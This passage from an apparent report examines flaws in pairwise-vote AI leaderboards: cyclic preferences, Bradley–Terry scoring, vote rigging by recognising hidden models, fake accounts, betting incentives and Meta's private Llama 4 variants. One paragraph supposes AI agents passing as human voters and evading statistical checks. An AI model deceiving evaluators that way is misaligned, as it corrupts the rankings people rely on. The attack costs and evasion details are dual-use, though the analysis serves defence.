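An AI judge's preferences can also form a cycle, which matters because many automatic safety tests use an AI judge. *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Xu, Ruis and colleagues, 2025) studied AlpacaEval, a test in which an AI judge compares every model with the same baseline model. The paper found that the judge's preferences were not transitive, so the ranking depended on the choice of baseline.

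If a judge prefers model A to B, B to C and C to A, the ranking depends on which model is the baseline. With B as the baseline, A wins and C loses, so A ranks first. With C as the baseline, B ranks first, and with A as the baseline, C ranks first.

The remedy was to compare each of 20 models with all the others and fit Bradley–Terry scores to the results. After a correction for answer length, the rank correlation with Arena's human ranking rose from 95.0% to 96.4%. A version with fewer comparisons did almost as well. The gain is small, and Arena's ranking also comes from Bradley–Terry scores, which may favour the new method. But the result supports using Bradley–Terry even when preferences are not fully transitive, because averaging over many opponents is more reliable than using one.

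Noise doesn't fully explain such inconsistencies. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) measured how far language models' choices fell short of strong transitivity and compared this with what random error around a single ranking would produce. The measured shortfall was significantly larger for every combination of model and dataset, even after controlling for prompt wording, option order and option labels. One explanation, suggested by the paper's title, is that a model may switch between several orderings, as a mixed crowd does.

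### What a Bradley–Terry score still means

If cycles are rare and small, a Bradley–Terry ranking remains a useful summary, because the best-fitting scores are still meaningful when the formula is false. When every pair has the same number of votes, these scores rank the models by their average win rate against all the others. Haghtalab, Procaccia and colleagues point out in *Pluralistic Leaderboards* that this is the same order as the Borda count, a voting method that gives an option one point for every option a voter ranks below it.

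A model's average win rate depends on its opponents. Suppose voters prefer A to B 51% of the time and A to C 51% of the time, but prefer B to C 90% of the time. A beats both of the others, so there is no cycle. But A's average win rate is 51% and B's is 69.5%, because B beats C so often. B's fitted score is more than 90 rating points higher than A's. If the site removed C, A would lead B by 7 points, even though voters' preferences had not changed.

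Adding more models like C would raise B's average further. Khalaf and colleagues object more generally that a model that beats every other may not come first in a Bradley–Terry ranking, and that duplicates of one model can change the order of the rest. Arena's weighting corrects for showing some pairs more often than others, but it can't determine which models should be on the site. Missing pairs add to the problem, because the order of two models that never met depends entirely on comparisons with other models and, as *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) notes, on the assumption that the sampling is unbiased.

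A safety score based on pairwise votes would estimate how often voters preferred a model to the others on the site. If many of the others were reckless, a high score might only mean that the model was better than those. Someone choosing between two leading models would learn more from their win rate against each other, which a site could publish next to the scores.

### Methods that allow cycles

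Other methods describe cycles instead of averaging them away. In 2018, David Balduzzi and colleagues at DeepMind proposed a rating system for AI agents that adds a cyclic term to the usual difference in scores:

log-odds of i beating j = rᵢ − rⱼ + cᵢⱼ

The scores r give the ranking, and the cyclic terms c describe what a ranking can't represent. *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* (2026) uses the same idea to model people's preferences between AI answers, and proves that the split is unique under two assumptions. The cyclic part must average to zero over all opponents.

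In the example of the three equal groups, all the scores r are equal and the cyclic part c is 0.69, the natural logarithm of 2, for each pair. In the table's row with win rates of 70%, 70% and 60%, neighbouring models differ by 0.42 in score and the cyclic part is 0.43. Even votes with a clear order can therefore have a cyclic part as large as the gap between neighbours.

*Beyond Bradley-Terry Models* (2024) gives each answer several numbers instead of one. In the simplest version, each answer has a direction on a circle, and it beats answers within half a turn on one side and loses to those on the other. Three answers spaced a third of a turn apart therefore form a cycle, in which A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A. The method is mainly for training models, where developers have many comparisons and don't need a ranking. On a leaderboard, estimating the extra numbers would take far more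 votes, and careless fitting would turn noise into apparent cycles.

Khalaf and colleagues start from maximal lotteries, a method from game theory. In the game, two players each name a model, and the point goes to whoever named the one voters prefer. A maximal lottery is a way of picking a model at random, with set probabilities, that no opponent can beat on average. If one model beats all the others, the lottery always picks it, as it did with Gemini 2.5 Pro on Arena's pooled votes. In the three-group cycle, the only such lottery gives each model a one-third chance. If the models were equal, any probabilities would work, so the method can distinguish a cycle from indifference.

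Khalaf and colleagues then looked for a lottery over models that did as well as possible with the language group that liked it least. The resulting lottery was spread over Gemini 2.5 Pro, DeepSeek R1, Llama 4 Maverick and Claude Opus 4. A set of complementary models is useful to someone choosing an assistant, but it does not rank the models on safety.

### A test for safety votes

No published study appears to have tested people's safety votes for cycles, and the existing data are poorly suited to such a test. HUMAINE's participants cast only about 22 decided safety votes for each pair of models. DICES raters judged single replies rather than comparing them. HH-RLHF compares only two answers to each prompt, and a cycle needs at least three.

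A suitable study would have perhaps six models answer the same dangerous and borderline prompts, and collect equally many safety votes on each of the 15 pairs. The usual statistical tests assume that preferences are transitive and look for evidence against it. A small study would pass these tests easily, because it would have little chance of detecting a cycle. *A Likelihood-Ratio Test for Verifying Weak Stochastic Transitivity* (Toyoda, 2026) instead assumes that weak transitivity fails until the votes show otherwise.

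The test considers every trio of models and both directions in which it could cycle. For each possible cycle, it adds up the evidence from the pairs whose majority goes the wrong way for that cycle:

evidence from one pair = 2n [x ln(2x) + (1 − x) ln(2 − 2x)]

Here n is the number of votes on the pair and x is the share that one model won. The result depends on the possible cycle with the least evidence against it. If that cycle's total is above 4.23, the researcher can conclude, at the 5% level, that the models have an order. Toyoda proves that this threshold works for any number of models when each pair has many votes.

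If the stronger model in each pair won 60% of the votes, 106 votes per pair would be enough to pass the threshold. At 55%, it would take 423. If ties were as common as they are on HUMAINE's safety question, getting 423 decided votes would take about 1,200 comparisons per pair, or 18,000 for all 15 pairs. That is about three quarters of the comparisons in HUMAINE. A reliable study would need more, because observed vote shares vary around their true values. Toyoda's method also requires independent votes and the same number of votes for every pair, so a site could not apply it directly to the votes it already has.

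If the models had an order, a second check could show whether the Bradley–Terry formula described it well. *Attention-Limited Reward Learning* (2026) describes such a check for 15,001 decided Arena votes. The check fits Bradley–Terry scores, uses them to simulate the same number of votes on each pair 2,000 times, and compares the cyclic patterns in the real votes with those that arise by chance in the simulations. According to the paper, pooling prompts and voters can itself create cyclic patterns.

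A safety study could address this by having some participants vote on all three pairs among three answers to the same prompt. If individuals rarely cycled but the crowd did, the natural solution would be separate rankings for different groups or kinds of prompt. If individuals often cycled, the site would do better to ask about each aspect of safety separately. Someone clicking at random would cycle a quarter of the time, so the study would also need to repeat some questions to measure carelessness.

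### Pluralistic Leaderboards

Votes can misrepresent what people want even when they contain no cycle. Haghtalab, Procaccia and colleagues (2026) object in *Pluralistic Leaderboards* that Bradley–Terry treats all votes as coming from one average person, when some users may want safety and others creativity. Their example has two populations choosing among six models, a to f.

Two populations each rank six models, labelled a to f. In the first, 60% of users rank them from a to f and 40% rank them in reverse. The second has ten equal groups with varied rankings, but everyone's favourite is a, b or c, and everyone puts f fourth. In both populations, the model earlier in the alphabet wins every pair by 60% to 40%, so Bradley–Terry gives the same ranking, a to f. If users try the top three models, everyone in the second population will find their favourite, but 40% of the first will find only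 the three models they like least.

Pairwise votes alone cannot reveal which population of raters a site has. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* describes a proof that identifying different types of rater requires rankings of at least three answers. To tell these types apart, a site therefore has to link several votes by the same person.

Haghtalab and colleagues' fairness criterion, local stability, requires that for every k, no more than 1/k of users prefer any one model outside the top k to all the models in it. In the divided population, 40% of users prefer f to a, b and c. That exceeds the 33% limit for a top three, so f must be among the first three, but it is within the 50% limit for a top two, so f need not be in the first two.

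The algorithm for choosing a fair set of models works in rounds:

1. It samples users and asks each to compare several pairs of models.
2. It builds a lottery over small sets of models, designed so that few users would prefer any one outside model to the set drawn.
3. From the sets in the lottery, it picks the one that leaves the fewest users unsatisfied. A user counts as satisfied if their favourite in this set is at least as good as their favourite in roughly a quarter of the lottery's draws.
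4. It repeats the process with the users who are still unsatisfied, adding a smaller set each time.

One version produces a ranking by choosing fair sets of 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on models, then listing their models in that order without repeats. A simpler version adds one model at a time to serve the users whom the earlier choices left unsatisfied.

The mathematical guarantee is much weaker than the criterion. For a single set, it allows slightly more than 16/k of users to prefer an outside model, so it rules out nothing until k exceeds 16. For the ranking with doubling sets, the limit is four times as high, so it rules out nothing in the top 64 places. The case for the method therefore depends on how well it does in simulations.

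Haghtalab and colleagues built those simulations from Arena's data on the top 20 models and the 20 largest prompt categories. They computed a Bradley–Terry ranking for each category, then generated artificial users whose preferences varied around these rankings. When users stayed close to their category's ranking, the overall Bradley–Terry ranking failed the fairness criterion for the top four and top five. With more variation, it failed only for the top five, and with the most variation it never failed. Both new methods met the criterion every time.

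The failure was mild. Haghtalab and colleagues list the rankings in the appendix to an earlier version of their paper. A preview version of Gemini 2.5 Pro was the favourite in two categories that together made up about 30% of users, but it came sixth overall. This explains the result, since 30% is above the limits for a top four (25%) and a top five (20%) but below the limit for a top three. The overall winner was the later release of Gemini 2.5 Pro, which came second in the larger of the two categories. Most of these users were therefore not shown their favourite, but they were shown a closely related model that their category also ranked highly.

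The method also needs more comparisons from each voter. In one run, the version with doubling sets used 39,080 artificial users, who typically made 24 comparisons each and sometimes as many as 95. The simpler version used 74,150 users and typically needed 5 comparisons each. Arena's early voters averaged fewer than three. The algorithm must choose each comparison based on earlier answers, so it can't run on votes a site has already collected. It assumes each user has one fixed ranking, although people may want different models for different prompts.

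Local stability could do harm on a safety leaderboard. Suppose model f answers dangerous requests, and the 40% who rank it first do so for that reason. Local stability would then require f to be in the top three. A site could avoid this by first excluding models that often comply with harmful requests, then using the pluralistic method to rank the rest on questions of style, such as how blunt a warning should be.

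## Vote rigging, fake accounts and voters with a stake

A developer, a fan or a gambler may vote to push a particular model up or down, regardless of its answers. Arena's main protection is hiding the models' names until after the vote. To rig the ranking, a voter has to recognise which model wrote an answer, then cast enough votes to change that model's rank. Researchers have shown that both are possible, but they tested the voting on copies of Arena's past votes, not on the live site.

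### Recognising a hidden model

Huang, Nasr and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards*, collected answers from 22 models and trained simple classifiers to tell one model's answers from the rest. With well-chosen prompts, the classifiers were right more than 95% of the time for most models. The team, which included Angelopoulos and Chiang of Arena, had warned the site in August 2024.

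Simple classifiers do worse when two models write alike, so Cho and Kim (2026), in *InterPol*, trained a small language model to identify which model wrote an answer. Shown two answers to an Arena prompt, it picked out GPT-4o's 91% of the time, Claude Sonnet 4's 95% of the time and Gemini 2.5 Pro's every time. It did nearly as well without seeing the prompt, so it must recognize models mostly by how they write rather than by how well they answer the question.

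Models can also be identified from their answers on the real site. Min, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging*, collected 360 answers by three models through Arena. Their classifier, choosing among 25 models, identified the right one for 328 of the answers. *Text-to-Image Models Leave Identifiable Signatures* (2025) reports that image generators can be identified from their output too. A developer can recognise its own model more easily than an outsider can, because it can keep records of what the model writes or train it to leave a hidden mark.

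A classifier with 95% accuracy could still raise many false alarms on a large leaderboard. Huang and colleagues tested their classifiers on equal numbers of answers from the target and from other models, but in their simulated leaderboard of 129 models, a given model would appear in only about 155 of every 10,000 battles. The classifier would detect the target in 147 of those. If it also raised a false alarm in 5% of the other battles, it would wrongly flag 492, so the attacker would cast more than three mistaken votes for every correct one. The mistaken votes would help other models more or less at random, which would make the attack slower and easier to notice but wouldn't undo it. The study's vote totals seem to leave out these mistaken votes, since the totals come to only about 1.5% of the battles.

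### How many votes it takes

Huang and colleagues simulated their attacks on about 1.7 million past votes. The attacker voted for the target model whenever they recognised it and skipped all other battles. Moving a model into first place took 696 votes from second and 3,127 from fifth. Raising a model one place usually took fewer than 1,000 votes.

The attacker had to enter 206,000 battles to cast those 3,127 votes, because most battles didn't include the target model. By January 2025 Arena had more than 190 models, and Min and colleagues estimated that any one of them appeared in about 1% of battles. They proposed that the attacker also vote in all the battles without the target.

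This works because a model's score depends on its rivals' results. Suppose voters have compared three models, with 100 votes on each pair:

| Pair | Votes for the first model | Votes for the second model |
|---|---|---|
| A against B | 49 | 51 |
| A against C | 60 | 40 |
| B against C | 60 | 40 |

Suppose model A has 109 wins, B has 111 and C has 80, with equally many votes on every pair. Bradley–Terry scores then rank the models by total wins, so B comes first. If three people who preferred B to C had voted for C instead, B would drop to 108 wins and A would lead, even though no vote involving A had changed.

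Votes on matchups that involve neither A nor its closest rival can also help A. If A has often beaten model C, extra wins for C over a fourth model make C look stronger, so A's old wins over C count for more. With enough votes, such chains connect every model on the site to every other.

Min and colleagues tested vote rigging on about 1.7 million votes for 129 models. Over 20,000 new battles, an attacker who voted only when the model they wanted to promote appeared raised it by about 4 places on average. An attacker who voted strategically in every battle raised it by about 10. In another test, the promoted model started in 92nd place and never appeared in a new battle. Voting only in its battles therefore had no effect, but voting strategically in every battle still raised it by 5 or 6 places.

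The paper's headline claim is that hundreds of rigged votes can be enough to improve a model's rank, but its main experiments used 20,000. Min and colleagues count every rigged battle as a vote, whereas Huang and colleagues count skipped battles separately. Cho and Kim report both numbers, from simulations on a smaller set of about 140,000 votes. They simulated one attacker who voted only for the target model and another who also voted against the top three models.

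| Simulation | Attacker votes | Battles entered | Votes cast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Huang and colleagues, Gemini 1.5 Pro | for the target only | 45,000 | 696 | 2nd to 1st |
| Huang and colleagues, Claude 3.5 Sonnet | for the target only | 206,000 | 3,127 | 5th to 1st |
| Huang and colleagues, Llama 13B | for the target only | 24,000 | 381 | 129th to 125th |
| Min and colleagues, several models | in every battle | 20,000 | 20,000 | up about 10 places |
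| Cho and Kim, o3 | for the target only | 45,800 | 1,618 | 5th to 1st |
| Cho and Kim, o3 | also against the top three | 22,200 | 3,066 | 5th to 1st |

Voting against rivals roughly halved the number of battles needed to move o3 to first place and cut the number needed to move it to second from 16,800 to 2,000.

A rise of 10 places means less in the middle of a table than at the top. Fleisig, Baumann and colleagues (2026), in *Leaderboard Hacking*, simulated attacks on about 100,000 Arena votes for 55 models and looked for what made a model easy to move. The most important factor for strategic voting was how many other models stood just above it. A model below a tight cluster can overtake several rivals with a small gain in score, while models in second to fourth place were harder to shift. Even so, moving a model up two or three places often took less than 2% of the total votes. (A ranking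 can also change with no attacker at all, when somebody removes a few ordinary votes, as *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings* (2025) found.)

### One person, many voters

In 2002 John Douceur, a computer scientist at Microsoft Research, described the Sybil attack, in which one person controls many identities that a system counts as separate people. Douceur was writing about networks of computers that share files or storage, but a public vote has the same weakness.

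Douceur considered two ways for a network to defend itself against fake identities. It can make each identity do some demanding work, but an attacker with ten times the resources of an ordinary member can do that work for ten identities. If the network tests identities at different times, the attacker can pass the tests one after another and create as many identities as they like. The network can also let trusted members vouch for newcomers, but this fails once the attacker controls enough members to vouch for more fake ones. Douceur concluded that without a central authority to certify identities, Sybil attacks are always possible except under unrealistic assumptions.

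Arena could act as that authority, since it runs the site. But votes are anonymous, and a network address identifies a voter only roughly. Arena has limited how many votes can come from one address in a day, so an attacker who wants to cast thousands quickly needs many addresses. Fake identities also make the votes seem to come from several hundred people.

### What the defences cost

Huang and colleagues put the price of an attack into a formula. If the attacker needs N actions (battles entered or votes cast) and the site allows m actions per account, the total is

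cost = ⌈N/m⌉ × price of an account + N × price of an action + cost of the classifier

The brackets mean that the number of accounts rounds up. With no defences, one account is enough and actions are almost free, so the main cost is the classifier, estimated at 440 dollars in the study. Defences work by raising the amount an attacker must spend on accounts or actions.

Requiring login makes fake accounts harder to create, because an attacker needs an email address, phone number or social media profile for each one, while an honest visitor usually has one already. But Huang and colleagues warn that people may use the site differently once they are no longer anonymous. This matters more for safety than for most topics, because someone who would test a chatbot with a question about poisons may be reluctant to do so under an account tied to their phone number.

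Rate limits cap the number of battles each account can vote in. With a limit of 100 battles per account, an attacker would need 2,060 accounts to move Claude 3.5 Sonnet from fifth to first. Huang and colleagues suggest basing the limit on the behaviour of ordinary users, for example by setting it at the median. Such a limit would remove many honest votes, because a small minority of voters cast a large share of the votes that Chen and colleagues studied.

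CAPTCHAs, the puzzles meant to tell people from programs, add a cost to each automated vote but don't stop anyone willing to pay it, because automated services sell solutions one at a time.

**Requiring new prompts** would make an attack more expensive if the attacker had to prepare a classifier for each one. Huang and colleagues estimate that this preparation would cost about 2.20 dollars per action if Arena ignored votes on previously used prompts. At that price, the 45,000 battles that took Gemini 1.5 Pro from second to first would cost 99,000 dollars. But Min and colleagues found that their classifier also worked on prompts outside its training data, which would avoid most of this expense.

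**Looking for unusual voters** raises the number of accounts an attacker needs, because each can cast only a few suspicious votes before the site notices. Huang and colleagues tested a check that estimates how likely a visitor's votes would be if they came from an ordinary user. When the target model wasn't in a battle, the check caught attackers who voted at random but missed those who followed the public ranking. The researchers then tried publishing a slightly wrong ranking, so that anyone who copied it would stand out. Adding more noise caught more attackers but made the ranking less accurate for everyone else.

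Such a check assumes that honest users have similar preferences, but the DICES studies found that people's preferences differ when they judge safety. If most visitors overlook a threat that one group recognises, members of that group will vote unusually often for the model that the majority rejects. A filter tuned to the majority could throw out their votes as suspicious.

**Hiding stylistic clues** would make it harder to recognize which model wrote an answer. Arena already discards battles in which an answer reveals the model's name. It could also strip the formatting, or have another model rewrite both answers in the same style, but then visitors would no longer be judging what the models wrote. This would defeat the purpose of a safety ranking, since a tactful refusal and a rude one might come out identical.

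Correcting the scores for style, which leaves the answers themselves unchanged, doesn't prevent rigging either. When Min and colleagues attacked a ranking that corrected for answer length, the target models still rose by about 4 places on average.

### What gets past them

Min and colleagues simulated three defences. One suspended any visitor who skipped or tied too many battles in a row. It removed about 80% of the gain an attacker got by voting only in battles where the target model appeared, but an attacker can avoid suspension by voting randomly in the other battles.

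The second was the check for unusual voters, which caught one version of the every-battle attack until the attacker cast ordinary votes in about 20% of battles. The detection rate then fell to 20%, and the attack lost less than 15% of its effect. Another version, which used only the public scores, was hard to detect from the start.

The last defence discarded any vote for a model if the existing scores gave its opponent more than a 70% chance of winning. The every-battle attacks still raised the target by 6 or 7 places, compared with 9 or 10 under a much looser filter. The 70% filter would also distort a ranking based on honest votes. On any pair it covers, it counts only new votes for the model already ahead, so that model's lead can grow even if voters have changed their minds. If the weaker model had become safer, the ranking would be slow to reflect the change.

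Fleisig and colleagues suggest instead changing the formula to give more weight to wins by models that do well overall. This makes it harder for a developer to raise its model's rank by submitting copies of weak models that its model beats more often than rivals do. The largest possible gain from ten such copies fell from 15 places to 8, but the average gain rose slightly, from 2.74 places to 2.81, so the change mainly prevents extreme cases.

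### Arena's defences, and AI agents as voters

When Huang and colleagues published their results in January 2025, Arena already had Cloudflare's bot protection, rate limits, and a check for malicious users. It was adding login and Google's reCAPTCHA.

Arena has since tightened its filters. On 17 September 2025 it began removing votes from users with "statistically anomalous voting patterns". It said it wanted to exclude arbitrary votes, which suggests the filter was aimed more at careless visitors than at disciplined attackers. In January 2026 it applied its filters more consistently, including the one for answers that reveal a model's identity, and began removing duplicate votes from its image and video rankings. In March it restricted voting on videos to the person who wrote the prompt. Until then, other members of a Discord chat community could also vote.

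All these measures make rigging more expensive, but it is unclear by how much, since Arena doesn't publish the share of planted votes its filters catch. Huang and colleagues concede that no defence can fully stop an attacker rich enough to hire many real people.

AI agents could replace the hired people. No published study appears to have tested whether agents can pass as human voters on Arena, so nobody outside the company can say how well its defences work against them. A current agent can easily write a plausible prompt, read two answers, wait a while and click. If it varied its prompts and mostly voted with the majority, its votes would also look normal under the statistical checks that Min and colleagues evaded.

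AI agents could bias a safety ranking even if nobody told them to favour a model. In Pasch's comparison, GPT-4o chose ethical refusals far more often than human voters did. If a site's visitors increasingly sent agents to vote for them, cautious models would rise in the ranking, and the site's operators might mistake this for a change in public opinion.

### Fans, employees, investors and bettors

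Many people with a stake in the ranking can favour a model without using fake accounts. A fan of one company may recognise its model's style after months of use and vote for it without considering this cheating. An employee knows the model even better. Arena's leaderboard policy of April 2026 sets no rule on whether a developer's staff may vote on its models. Investors also have a motive, because the rankings affect publicity, funding and revenue, as Fleisig and colleagues note. None of the studies measured how many votes such people cast.

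Some voters can help their favourite model without recognising its answers. In what Fleisig and colleagues call strategic prompting, the voter picks a subject on which the model does unusually well, then votes sincerely for the better answer. In their simulation, Reka Core rose from 33rd place to 18th when the added battles were all in Hungarian. Other models rose by up to 14 places when the added prompts differed only in broad features such as creativity or mathematical content. The simulation added up to 10,000 battles in each case, but as few as 500 sometimes changed a model's rank. A filter for false votes can't catch this, because the votes are sincere. The remedy is to group similar prompts and give each group a fixed weight, so somebody has to decide how much each subject should count.

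Bettors have the clearest motive to rig votes. In January 2025, according to Mousterou (2025), the betting site Polymarket was taking bets on which company would have the top AI model at the end of the month, as ranked by Arena. Google stood at 83% and OpenAI's ChatGPT at 13%. Castle's *Will prediction markets turn your platform into a bot target* describes a similar market that pays out according to which company leads Arena's text ranking at noon, New York time, on 31 December 2026. A bettor doesn't need to work for any of the companies to profit from false votes, which only have to stay in the count until noon that day.

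Castle sells protection against bots, so it has an interest in the danger, but its account of the incentives is sound. Rigging is profitable if the increase in the chance of winning, multiplied by the payout, exceeds the cost. If a campaign cost $99,000, as in the example with new prompts, and raised the chance of winning a fairly priced bet from 20% to 70%, it would break even on a payout of $198,000. A cheaper attack would break even on a smaller bet.

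Castle also recounts how a sudden rise in plays in June 2026 took a song to the top of Spotify's daily US chart, when bettors on the site Kalshi had been giving it about a 2.5% chance of reaching number one that month. Spotify later removed more than 500,000 artificial plays and moved the song down to fourth, but Kalshi had already paid out. Nobody has shown publicly that bettors were behind the artificial plays. Even so, if Arena took a week to filter out false votes, it would protect people who read the ranking later, but bettors could already have collected their winnings.

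### What the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem says

Allan Gibbard in 1973 and Mark Satterthwaite in 1975 proved that no reasonable voting method is immune to strategic voting. Their result covers any method that picks one winner from voters' rankings without using chance, when at least three options could win and voters may rank them in any order. Under any such method, either one voter always decides the result, or a voter can sometimes get a result they like better by misreporting their ranking.

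The three people who switched their votes from B to C in the earlier example show how this happens with paired votes. If they most wanted A to come first, they achieved that by saying C was better than B, which they didn't believe. Using paired ballots doesn't prevent this, because Gibbard's version of the theorem covers every kind of ballot. Replacing Bradley–Terry with another formula that names a winner wouldn't prevent it either.

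Bradley–Terry may be more vulnerable to manipulation than most ranking methods because it is related to the Borda count. Fleisig and colleagues point out that Kiribati uses the Borda count in some elections, and that researchers have documented strategic voting there and the nomination of extra candidates to help a favourite. Nauru uses a variant that gives less weight to lower places, and the same tactics seem to work less well there.

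The theorem guarantees that an opportunity for strategic voting exists somewhere, but it doesn't establish how often one arises, how many votes it takes or whether a voter could know enough to use it. It also doesn't apply to choices between only two options. A person who cares only about which of two answers wins has no reason to vote for the one they think is worse, so the only reason to vote strategically in a battle is to influence the wider ranking.

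Voting methods that use chance can also remove the incentive to lie. Gibbard showed in 1977 that if a site drew two models at random and let a majority choose between them, no voter would gain by lying, because no other model could win. But such a site would often pick a mediocre model.

The theorem also assumes one vote per person, so it doesn't cover fake accounts. And it takes voters' preferences as given. Someone who has bet on Google and votes for Google's model in every battle is voting truthfully by the theorem's standard, because they want Google to win, but the same vote is false on a ballot that asks which answer is safer. A safety ranking needs voters' judgments, and the site would still not learn those from a method that gave everyone a reason to reveal their preferences.

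### Whether anyone has rigged a live ranking

Nobody is confirmed to have rigged Arena's live ranking. Arena told Huang and colleagues that it was not aware of any attempt, and its changelog from August 2025 to October 2026 lists new filters but no attack. At least one anonymous forum user has claimed to have rigged the votes and profited from bets on the result. Arena's operators disputed the claim, and no public evidence shows who is right.

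This silence is only weak evidence that the ranking hasn't been manipulated. In the simulations, the most effective attacks were also hard to distinguish from normal voting. Outsiders can't check for manipulation themselves because Arena releases only part of its data.

The simulations have limits too. Fleisig and colleagues mostly assumed that the attacker could identify the models. Cho and Kim say their totals show relative risk, not what it would take to attack the real site. None of the attacks had to get past all of Arena's defences.

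Arena could answer much of this with a controlled test. It could let an outside team attack the live site from accounts known only to an auditor, remove those votes before publishing the ranking, and report how many of them its filters had caught. Fleisig and colleagues recommend similar tests of live rankings but did not run any themselves, for ethical reasons.

### Why a safety category is cheaper to capture

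An attacker needs more votes to move a model that already has more votes. Suppose a model has won half of its n battles and an attacker adds k wins. Its share of wins becomes (n/2 + k)/(n + k). Gaining 10 rating points requires a share of 51.4%, so k must be just under 3% of n. In simulations, Fleisig and colleagues also found that the effort needed grew roughly in proportion to the number of votes in the dataset.

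The table applies this to three rankings, assuming that votes are spread evenly over the models and that the attacker always recognises the target.

| Ranking | Battles per model | Extra wins for 10 points | Battles to enter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arena's text ranking, 9.2 million votes on 427 models | 43,300 | about 1,280 | about 270,000 |
| A safety category with 3% of those votes | 1,300 | 39 | about 8,300 |
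| A separate site with 500 votes on 20 models | 50 | 2 | 20 |

The safety category is easier to rig because it has few votes. The separate site also has few models, so the target appears in one battle out of ten, which gives an attacker more chances to vote for it. With so few models, a rise of 10 points might not change the target's rank, but a rise of 100 points would still take only 20 extra wins. Real attacks on Arena could need fewer battles than the table shows, because the site retires old models and shows new and leading ones more often.

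The category's small size also wouldn't slow the attacker down. Honest votes on dangerous prompts would arrive slowly, but visitors write their own prompts, so an attacker could make every one of theirs dangerous. The attacker could also spread thirty-nine votes over a handful of accounts without any of them appearing unusually active.

Dangerous prompts may also make the models easier to recognise. Requests that break safety rules were among the most revealing of the eight types of prompt that Huang and colleagues tried, probably because developers train their models to decline in particular ways. A voter could identify a model that always opens with the same apology or recommends the same kind of helpline.

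An attacker may not need to recognise a model to rig votes in its favour. Suppose the target model refuses 90% of dangerous prompts and each rival refuses 60%. Someone who always votes for the refusal, and skips the battle when both models refuse or both comply, will vote for the target in 36% of its battles and for the rival in 6%. The target therefore wins 86% of the votes this person casts in its battles. Supporters of a permissive model could do the same by always voting for the answer that complies.

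These votes would look the same whether they came from the attacker or from someone who sincerely believes that refusing is safer. Arena's checks would probably flag the sincere voter, because most of its visitors vote against refusals. A site that recruits its voters, as Prolific did for HUMAINE, avoids much of this problem because an outsider can't simply add more voters. It would still have to make sure that the people it pays cast their votes themselves.

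## Llama 4 and private testing: how developers shaped their own rankings

A developer can raise its model's rank without any false votes by choosing which version of the model voters see. In April 2025, Meta reached second place on Arena, then called LMArena, with a version of its Llama 4 Maverick model that the public could not download. Later that month, researchers reported that Meta had privately tested 27 versions on the site just before the launch.

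### Two versions of Maverick

Meta's *The Llama 4 herd* (2025), published on 5 April, reported an LMArena score of 1417 for Maverick and attributed it to "an experimental chat version". It invited readers to download Maverick but did not explain how the downloadable version differed from the experimental one. Testers soon found that the model did much better on LMArena than elsewhere, as The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025) reported.

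On 8 April, LMArena announced that it was releasing more than 2,000 of the experimental version's battles. The model's answers in them were long and heavily formatted, with frequent emoticons. LMArena said Meta "should have made it clearer" that it had customised the model "to optimize for human preference" (quoted in Willison, 2025). LMArena also said it would add the downloadable version and update its policies. By 12 April, the downloadable version ranked 32nd.

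The fall of 30 places may overstate the difference, because many models in the table had nearly the same score. But LMArena's correction for length and formatting would not have revealed that difference. With the correction on, the experimental version dropped only from second to fifth, so voters probably also liked things about it that the correction didn't measure.

Heise's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* notes that no rule expressly forbade customised models and that the name on the leaderboard included the word "Experimental". Ahmad Al-Dahle, Meta's head of generative AI, denied that the company had trained Llama 4 on test questions, and blamed uneven results on services that were still setting the model up. His denial doesn't answer the complaint about LMArena, because a developer can tune a model to please voters without seeing test questions.

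### Counting the private versions

Developers had been testing unreleased models on the site under codenames for at least a year. Willison's *12 posts tagged "lm-arena"* describe a "gpt2-chatbot" that appeared in April 2024 and that an error message revealed to be OpenAI's. According to LMArena's *Celebrating Community Impact*, the site had run more than 300 private tests by the time it had ranked 400 public models.

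*The Leaderboard Illusion* investigated who was running these tests. Its researchers came from several universities and research institutes and from Cohere, an AI company that had complained to LMArena about how rarely its models appeared. From January to March 2025, the team's software entered about 150 battles a day, 5,864 in all, and asked the models who they were. LMArena's filter for answers that reveal a model's identity should have kept these battles out of the ranking.

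The team traced 64 private models to ten developers and could not identify the developers of another 14. Meta had 27, Google 10 and Amazon 7, while academic labs had none. Meta had another 16 on the leaderboard for models that interpret images. Some attributions could be wrong, since a model may name the wrong developer, but LMArena did not dispute Meta's count in its reply. The study period happened to cover the run-up to Llama 4, and other companies may have tested just as heavily before their own launches.

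Nobody outside Meta and LMArena knows how the 27 versions scored, or whether the experimental Maverick had the highest score among them.

### The best of 27

Picking the highest-scoring version of a model makes the model look better than it is, even if all the versions are equally good. Suppose 27 equally good versions each receive about 1,200 votes, which gives each rating a standard error of 10 points. Some versions will score too high by luck and others too low. The highest of the 27 scores is on average 2.0 standard errors above the true value, so the winner looks about 20 points better than it is. This error is nearly three times Gemini 4 Carbon's lead at the top of Arena's text ranking in November 2026.

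| Equally good variants tested | Average gain from luck, 1,200 votes each | Average gain from luck, 3,000 votes each |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 points | 0 points |
| 3 | 8 points | 5 points |
| 10 | 15 points | 10 points |
| 27 | 20 points | 13 points |
| 50 | 22 points | 14 points |

*The Leaderboard Illusion* tested this on the live site with two identical copies of Aya-Vision-8B, a Cohere model. One scored 1,069 and the other 1,052, with four other models between them. The gap is only slightly larger than the standard error of the difference, so it was ordinary luck. The paper also tested two different versions of a larger model, which scored 1,097 and 1,059 with nine models between them, a gap that is harder to explain by luck alone.

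When variants differ in quality, the highest score reflects both quality and luck. Suppose the true ratings of 27 variants have a standard deviation of 20 points and each measurement has a standard error of 10. The measured scores then have a standard deviation of √(20² + 10²), or about 22 points, so the winner scores about 45 points above the average variant. Luck accounts for 10²/(20² + 10²), or one fifth, of that lead, which is about 9 points, and the winner is truly better than average by the other 36.

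This distinction explains much of the dispute over the size of the effect. *The Leaderboard Illusion* treats the whole gain as a distortion. In its revised simulation, testing 20 differing variants raised the best score by about 50 points, though a summary box in the same paper lists a gain of about 100 for 10 variants. In *Feedback on Figure 7*, a technical comment on the simulation, LMArena objects that finding the better variant is "part of a benchmark's job" and that only luck counts as bias. LMArena's simulation of 50 identical variants with 3,000 votes each produced a gain of about 11 points, close to the 14 in the table.

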